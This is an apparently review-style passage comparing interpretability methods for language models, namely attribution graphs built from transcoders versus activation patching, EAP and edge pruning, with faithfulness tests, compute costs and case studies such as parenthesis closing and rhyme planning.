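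The present-tense features also affect the original model. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Setting them to −0.7 times their normal value changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and the same intervention had a similar effect for an invented licence.

This is good evidence that the CLT graph misses something. The per-layer graph could still be wrong elsewhere, and the researchers accept that the CLT could be the more faithful of the two on this prompt. The comparison used the same model and text, but the two transcoders came from different projects, so differences in training may explain part of the disagreement.

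### Do the strongest edges hold up?

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) ran one of the largest tests of individual edges. They drew graphs of 300 conversations in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with three kinds of sparse autoencoder. Each node was a feature of a whole message instead of a single token. For the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, they nudged the source feature in the original model and measured the change in the target's pre-activation, for a total of 36,000 interventions.

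The sign of the edge matched the sign of the effect in at least 95% of cases on every graph. Their sizes agreed less well, and the correlations between them fell as conversations got longer. Der and colleagues attribute this to effects that a first-order estimate leaves out and that build up over longer text.

Part of the mismatch comes from the test itself. An edge's weight includes the activation of its source, but the test nudged every feature by the same amount, so even perfect gradients would not have given a perfect correlation. The test also covers only the strongest edges, so it can't show whether the graphs missed important connections.

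*DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar test to an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. It traces circuits with per-layer transcoders, then ablates single sources in the original model. The paper describes its results as comparable to those of Ameisen and colleagues, though the tests differ somewhat. The 86 target nodes came from the paper's own case studies, so they may not be typical.

### When an intervention switches features on

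An attribution graph normally includes only features that were active before the intervention. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures how often this causes errors. Most tests used TopK sparse autoencoders, which score every feature, keep the k highest and set the rest to zero. The main example uses a pair of autoencoders for neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, with k set to 16 out of 32,768 features.

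The table shows an invented case with k = 2. Ablating an earlier feature changes the scores only slightly.

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Activation before | Activation after | Graph's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |

B drops out of the top two and C takes its place. Even if its estimates of the scores are exact, the graph predicts a small fall in B and no change in C. Li measures the error as a share of the true change, so a perfect prediction has an error of 0 and a prediction of no change has an error of 1. The error here is about 0.95.

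Ablating one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases, depending on the pair of autoencoders. For the main pair, the median error was 0.739 for the standard graph and 0.121 for Li's alternative, the margin graph. The margin graph adds the predicted changes to every feature's score and then picks the top k again.

The problem depends heavily on the selection rule. With autoencoders that keep every positive score, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. Li did not test Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs, which use a separate threshold for each feature.

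Li then asked whether better predictions of the features also give better predictions of the model's behaviour. Li tested this on subject-verb agreement, using the same pair of autoencoders. Li inserted each set of predicted activations into the model, ran the remaining layers, and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the change the real intervention caused. The table shows the average error over 4,893 interventions.

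| Activations inserted into the model | Error in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Standard graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| Standard graph's prediction plus random extra features | 0.185 |
| Original activations (no change) | 0.237 |
| True activations after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

The standard graph's error was about 38% lower than the "no change" baseline's. The margin graph and the true activations both did worse than the baseline. The features alone were therefore not enough to predict the output, even when their true activations were used.

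The autoencoder's error term explains this. When C replaces B in the example, the autoencoder's output suddenly changes direction, although the scores barely change. In the real model, the error term changes too and cancels much of the jump. Li's test kept the old error term, so the jump remained.

Circuit tracing makes a similar assumption by treating the error nodes in an attribution graph as constant when a feature changes. This could matter most on long paths. When Li predicted effects across two successive parts of the model through features in the middle, the error was 0.884 for the standard graph and 0.999 for the margin graph. Estimating the effect through both parts without converting it into features gave an error of 0.053.

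This is a reason for caution about multi-step predictions, but it doesn't measure how badly CLT graphs do, because Li's graphs connect autoencoders instead of transcoders and let attention respond. The output test also covered only one task in a very small model.

### Patching features after a factual edit

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, instead derived predictions from the differences between two attribution graphs. They made a small change to Gemma-2 2B's weights to edit a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, which they changed from Paris to Rome. They then graphed the original and edited models using the same CLT. Features that disappeared after the edit should support the old answer, and features that appeared should support the new one. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, a feature for the Louvre disappeared and one for Romulus and Remus appeared.

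Across eight edits that patched these features in the original model, changing a single feature rarely moved the answer's logit much. This fits Ameisen and colleagues' explanation that models and transcoders often split a concept across several features, but it also limits what one can predict from a single node in a graph.

Patching groups of features had much larger effects. Friedman and Song compared the top 5% of features from their method with groups of the same size chosen by influence alone. They repeated the comparison using only features that had changed more than features typically did on prompts about unedited facts. The table shows the results for 24 edits.

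| Test | Features chosen by Circuit-Diff | Features chosen by influence |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer's logit | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Raise it, filtered features only | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Lower the old answer's logit | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower it, filtered features only | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Groups of features chosen by comparing the two graphs and groups chosen by influence alone both moved the logits substantially more than random groups or groups chosen by activation. Comparing the graphs helped find features that could introduce a new answer, but influence alone was as good or better for finding features whose suppression removed the old one. This is further evidence that influence identifies features that affect the model's output.

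The sizes of these effects are less informative. Friedman and Song multiplied activations by factors as extreme as 8 or −8 and reported each group at its best strength and layer range. A fall of about 42 logits is far more than needed to change an answer, so it shows what the features can do when scaled this strongly rather than how much they normally contribute.

The edit also made the CLT a worse match for the model. On prompts about the edited fact, the graph's replacement score fell by about 0.3, while its completeness score fell by about 0.06. This poorer match may explain why some features seemed to appear or disappear.

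### How a faithfulness score differs

The tests in this section usually change one feature or group of features and leave the rest of the model running. They then compare the effects on later features, on the output or on the whole residual stream. A faithfulness test, by contrast, ablates everything outside a circuit.

A method can pass either kind of test and fail the other. The CLT for the toy network matches the correct output on every input, so testing only the output reveals no problem. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) raises the same objection to faithfulness and completeness, and adds a third score, causality, which measures whether the connections in a circuit reflect real causal effects.

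A graph with accurate edges can also be incomplete. Suppose a model's output is 4, with the features in a graph contributing 2 and the error nodes contributing the other 2. Ablating each feature might lower the output by exactly the predicted amount. But ablating everything except those features would reduce the output to 2. If the fully ablated model outputs 0, the graph's faithfulness is 0.5.

Ameisen and colleagues check whether changing a feature has the effects that the graph predicts. They don't require every feature in a graph to be necessary, because several mechanisms may support the same answer in parallel. Their approach can therefore confirm a minor contribution that a search for the smallest faithful circuit would discard.

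None of these studies ran the same test on an attribution graph and a patching circuit, so a correlation of 0.72 between influence and ablation effects is not comparable to a faithfulness of 0.72.

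## What does each method cost, and how do researchers choose?

Circuit tracing takes a lot of work at the start, when researchers train transcoders for the model, and at the end, when they read each graph. Patching needs no transcoders, but researchers must write pairs of prompts for every task, and the computation can take from seconds to more than a thousand GPU-hours. The figures for circuit tracing and patching come from separate studies of different models, so comparisons between them are rough.

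### Counting passes

One common measure is how many times a method runs the model. A forward pass produces the output, and a backward pass computes gradients. These are the counts for one pair of prompts, with five steps for EAP-IG:

| Method | GPT-2 small, 32,491 edges | A model with a million edges |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every edge | 32,491 forward, plus 2 to store activations | 1,000,000 forward, plus 2 |
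| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | The same |
| EAP-IG | 6 forward, 5 backward | The same |

Zhang and colleagues note that the gradient methods need the same number of passes however many edges there are. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that exact patching gets slower as models grow. Syed and colleagues found that exact patching took too much compute even for GPT-2 small and left it out of two of their three comparisons.

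Separating token positions further increases the number of edges to score. On IOI, Haklay and colleagues had about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

Bhaskar and colleagues measured running times directly, using the same model (GPT-2 small), task (IOI) and type of GPU (one H100) for three methods:

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
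| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 11.3 hours | Too slow to run |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 43 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 49 minutes | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning took about the same time in each column because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps. EAP processes every example, so it was slower than Edge Pruning on the largest dataset. But EAP's ranking provides circuits of every size, whereas ACDC and Edge Pruning need a new run for each size.

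ACDC's running time gives a rough estimate of how long edge-by-edge patching would take on a larger model. Llama-3.1-8B has around a million edges, about 31 times as many as GPT-2 small, and each pass needs roughly 65 times as much computation. If running time grew in proportion to both, the 5.2-hour search would take about 430 days on one GPU.

EAP still takes little compute on somewhat larger models. In *Discursive Circuits* (2025), EAP took about a minute, using 32 examples, to find a circuit in GPT-2 medium for one type of relation between sentences. Zhang and Wang also describe a compromise called Guided-AP, which runs a few exact patches and uses them to correct the gradient estimates for everything else.

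### Learned masks on a 13-billion-parameter model

Masks can handle large models, but they take a lot of compute. Each Edge Pruning run on CodeLlama-13B took about 35 hours on 32 H100s, or 1,120 GPU-hours, and produced one circuit. CodeLlama-13B is the largest model in the mask studies discussed so far, ahead of the Gemma 9B model that Caples and colleagues used.

A project needs more compute than its successful runs use. Bhaskar and colleagues put their total at around 5,000 GPU-hours, more than twice what the two CodeLlama circuits took.

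### Training a transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the resources needed to train cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for two open models. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report an actual training run on a smaller model in *CLT-Forge*.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | 1 million | 300 million | 136, measured |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 2 million | 1 billion | 210, estimated |
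| Gemma 2 (9B) | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844, estimated |

The 9B transcoder takes 18 times as much compute to train as the 2B one. It has more features and trains on more text, and each feature needs longer decoder vectors for more layers.

The estimates may be too low, because they assume the GPUs reach 50% of their maximum speed. If GPU time depended only on the number of features and tokens, the 2B estimate would imply about 33 H100-hours for the Llama run. The actual run took four times that, even though Llama-3.2 (1B) is a smaller model.

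Training also needs a lot of storage, because the transcoder learns from the model's activations at every layer. Saving these for the 300 million tokens would have taken about 20 terabytes, but Draye and colleagues reduced this to around 4 by storing the numbers less precisely and compressing them.

Per-layer transcoders take less compute than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for a given number of features. A CLT has more decoder parameters by a factor of about half the model's layer count, or roughly 13 in a 26-layer model. But CLTs need fewer features to perform equally well, and Ameisen and colleagues found that they performed at least as well as per-layer transcoders for the same training budget.

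Many researchers no longer need to train their own transcoders. By November 2025, Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library offered them for models of up to 14 billion parameters. A later version also lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-OSS (20B). Models the library doesn't cover generally still need new transcoders.

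### The cost of one graph

Circuit tracing needs a backward pass for every node whose inputs it calculates. By default, circuit-tracer includes at most 7,500 features and ten output tokens, so one graph can take up to 7,510 backward passes. The library runs these in about 30 batches of 256.

An attribution graph can take more backward passes than many patching studies need for a whole task. In their work on mixed mechanisms, Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to find each circuit. For that many prompts, EAP would need 600 backward passes, and EAP-IG with five steps would need 3,000. Some of a graph's passes are shorter, since tracing from a feature in an early layer covers only the layers before it, but a graph clearly doesn't save computation compared with EAP.

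Researchers can still compute a graph on modest hardware. Hanna and colleagues report that a free Google Colab GPU is enough for Gemma-2 (2B), partly because their library loads most of the transcoder from disk only when needed. They recommend up to 40 gigabytes of GPU memory for larger models. The website Neuronpedia runs the library for users without a GPU, and Lindsey and colleagues counted more than 7,000 graphs made there by the time of their 2025 review.

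Testing a graph takes little additional compute. Friedman and Song ran 154,345 interventions on Gemma-2 2B in 10.3 hours on one GPU, about a quarter of a second each.

### When does a transcoder pay for itself?

A transcoder costs a lot once and then works for any prompt, while a learned mask costs a lot for every task. The number of tasks at which the transcoder becomes cheaper is

T / (M − G)

where T is the cost of training the transcoder, M is the cost of a mask for one task, and G is the cost of the graphs for one task. Take a research team that wants to study Gemma 2 9B and has to train its own CLT. Suppose that:

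- T is 3,844 GPU-hours, as Ameisen and colleagues estimated.
- M is 775 GPU-hours, which is the CodeLlama figure scaled down in proportion to model size.
- G is 2 GPU-hours, for 20 graphs at an assumed 0.1 GPU-hours each.
- Every run succeeds the first time.

The transcoder then pays for itself after 3,844 / 773 = 4.97, or about five tasks. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Tasks needed |
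|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Mask costs grow faster than model size, so M is about 630 | 7 |
| The CLT costs four times the estimate, as the Llama run suggests | 20 |
| A public transcoder is available | 1 |
| The alternative is EAP instead of a mask | Never |

The second row reflects the move from GPT-2 small to CodeLlama, which is about 100 times as large and needed about 1,500 times as many GPU-hours. For the last row, scaling up EAP's 21 seconds gives about 0.4 GPU-hours per task, which is less than the 20 graphs take. Even if the graphs took no GPU-hours, the CLT would have to be used on more than 9,000 tasks before its total fell below EAP's.

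A team choosing between circuit tracing and EAP can therefore justify a new transcoder only if it expects the graphs to save human time or reveal something that EAP wouldn't. Savings in computing time can't justify it.

### Writing prompts and reading graphs

Much of the human work in patching comes before the computation. Rai and colleagues prepared 600 prompts for finding each circuit and 200 for testing it, across 32 versions of their tasks, or 25,600 in all. Templates can generate most of these prompts. It is harder to design a corrupted prompt that changes the right answer and little else, and then check that the model can do the task.

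Existing datasets are sometimes too small. Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to study true-or-false expressions, but the standard set had only 250 examples, so they wrote a program to generate several thousand more.

Most of the human work in circuit tracing comes after the graph is generated. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite a figure of about two hours for an experienced person to read the graph of one prompt. They add that even a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B typically produces a graph with 600 to 5,000 features.

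Suppose it takes an eight-hour day to write and check a set of paired prompts, which is enough time to read four graphs. A researcher studying a single answer would save time with a graph, but reading 20 graphs to understand a whole task would take a working week. This comparison understates the time patching takes, because a list of heads or edges also needs interpretation, which Bhaskar and colleagues mostly left undone for their CodeLlama circuits.

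Birardi and Paulo tried to automate the reading of attribution graphs. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, and fixed rules then group features by how they respond. On the Dallas prompt, this method sorted 458 features into eight groups, while a person had sorted 21 features into five groups.

Birardi and Paulo compared the two sets of labels by taking questions about the other 49 states and trying to change each answer to "Austin" by amplifying the Dallas graph's features. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human groups and none with random features. The test with human groups still used automatic labels to choose which features to suppress, because only the Dallas graph had human labels.

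The automatic method's success varied widely by subject. It changed the answer in 77.8% of swaps for questions about books, 72.8% for states, 41.7% for products and 18.9% for paintings. For every subject, the researchers tried several combinations of groups and strengths and counted the best.

### Closing parentheses

Some researchers choose the slower form of patching because the faster one fails. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied why language models make mistakes when closing parentheses in code. After "print(str(str(454", for example, a model should produce three closing parentheses, which are a single token in its vocabulary. They tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. All seven could reliably close one or two parentheses, but the four GPT-2 models never closed four correctly.

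The researchers found in early trials that edge attribution patching and similar approximations didn't produce reasonably faithful circuits. They give no figures, so it isn't clear how badly the methods failed. They switched to exact patching, but to limit the computation they tested only attention heads and left every MLP layer in the circuit. CodeLlama-7b has 1,024 heads and, by their count, 131,072 neurons, so including the neurons would have required about 129 times as many patched runs.

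The study's main goal was to correct the errors by amplifying helpful heads, and the patching results were only partly useful for this. Amplifying the heads that patching ranked highest worked well in the larger models but didn't fix the four-parenthesis errors in most of the GPT-2 models. A simpler ranking, based on which tokens each head directly promotes, worked in almost every model.

Patching also finds heads that perform intermediate steps, and amplifying those can lower accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying ten heads from the simpler ranking raised accuracy on four parentheses to about 100%. Also amplifying five heads that patching had found at earlier token positions lowered it to 4%.

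Attribution graphs would have made this study harder. None of the seven models is on circuit-tracer's list, so the researchers would probably have had to train transcoders for all of them. The graphs would also have left out an important step. One head in CodeLlama closes parentheses more accurately than the whole model does, and it attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. A standard graph could show the result of this attention, but not how the head finds the right name.

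But patching only the heads left out what individual neurons do. With the simpler method, the researchers found a CodeLlama neuron that promotes one closing parenthesis when its activation is negative and three or four when it is positive. An attribution graph built from neurons or transcoder features could have included a unit like this.

### Ambiguous sentences

The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with "he was arrested", in which case the file is what the suspect changed, or with "was discarded", in which case "the file" begins a new clause. A model reading the fragment has to favour one interpretation before it reads the words that determine which is right.

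The 2025 review by Lindsey and colleagues, citing Hanna and Mueller, describes features in Llama-3.2 (1B) that help settle this. Some represent the end of a clause, and others the subject of a sentence. Feature circuits suggested that the model uses these features to choose an interpretation, and changing their activations changed how the model continued the fragment.

Patching heads and layers would have been an awkward way to find this mechanism. The usual design needs a clean prompt with a right answer and a corrupted prompt with a different one, but both continuations of this fragment are grammatical. Researchers could add a comma after "changed" to force one reading and then patch between the two versions. That would show where the model represents the difference, but they would still have to work out that the model is representing the end of a clause. Before writing the prompts, they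 would also need to suspect that clause boundaries matter.

The feature circuit helped identify what to test. The intervention then provided the evidence that the model uses these features, much as a patching experiment would.

### Planning a rhyme

A model writing the second line of a couplet might choose the rhyming word in advance or only when it reaches the end of the line. Birardi and Paulo describe a 2026 study in which Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder circuits to distinguish these possibilities. Features counted as planning only if they predicted the word before the model wrote it and affected which word it wrote.

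The graph helps test the first condition because a researcher can look for features of rhyming words at earlier tokens without knowing which word to expect. Testing the second condition requires an intervention. A feature for the right word might appear early because the model represents several possible rhymes, without affecting which word it outputs.

With patching alone, researchers could compare a first line that ends in "bent" with one that ends in a word from another rhyme family. This could show which positions carry information about the rhyme. But patching whole heads or layers wouldn't easily show whether that information is only the required sound or also includes a specific word already selected.

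Features don't always make this distinction clear either. For words that rhyme with "bent", Lindsey and colleagues found features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", along with features for the rhyme itself. They couldn't tell whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder had split one mechanism into pieces.

### Adding a second prompt to circuit tracing

Researchers who use attribution graphs sometimes write paired prompts too, because a graph normally leaves out inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku this way. Their second prompt used an unknown name, so they could search only the features active for that name instead of the millions that were inactive on the first prompt.

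Hanna and colleagues used a second prompt to find features for an intervention. Their graph of the Dallas question in Gemma-2 (2B) contained Texas features but no California features, so they made another graph for a question about Oakland. They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 on the Dallas prompt and set the California features to ten times their Oakland values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%.

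Patching could have tested the same contrast without a second graph, by copying activations from the Oakland run into the Dallas run. This would have automatically included the effects of units that were inactive on the Dallas prompt. But copying a whole layer's activations would transfer information about the city as well as the state, so a change in the answer wouldn't show that the state was responsible. With two graphs, the researchers could change the state features separately, though they had to read and label both first.

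Testing a feature on other prompts can also correct its label. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature that was most active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it looked like a feature for that word. On five other prompts, it was most active on various small words just before "capital", so it appears to promote "capital" as the next word. Patching the feature on the Dallas prompt could have shown that it affected the answer, but not that its label was wrong.
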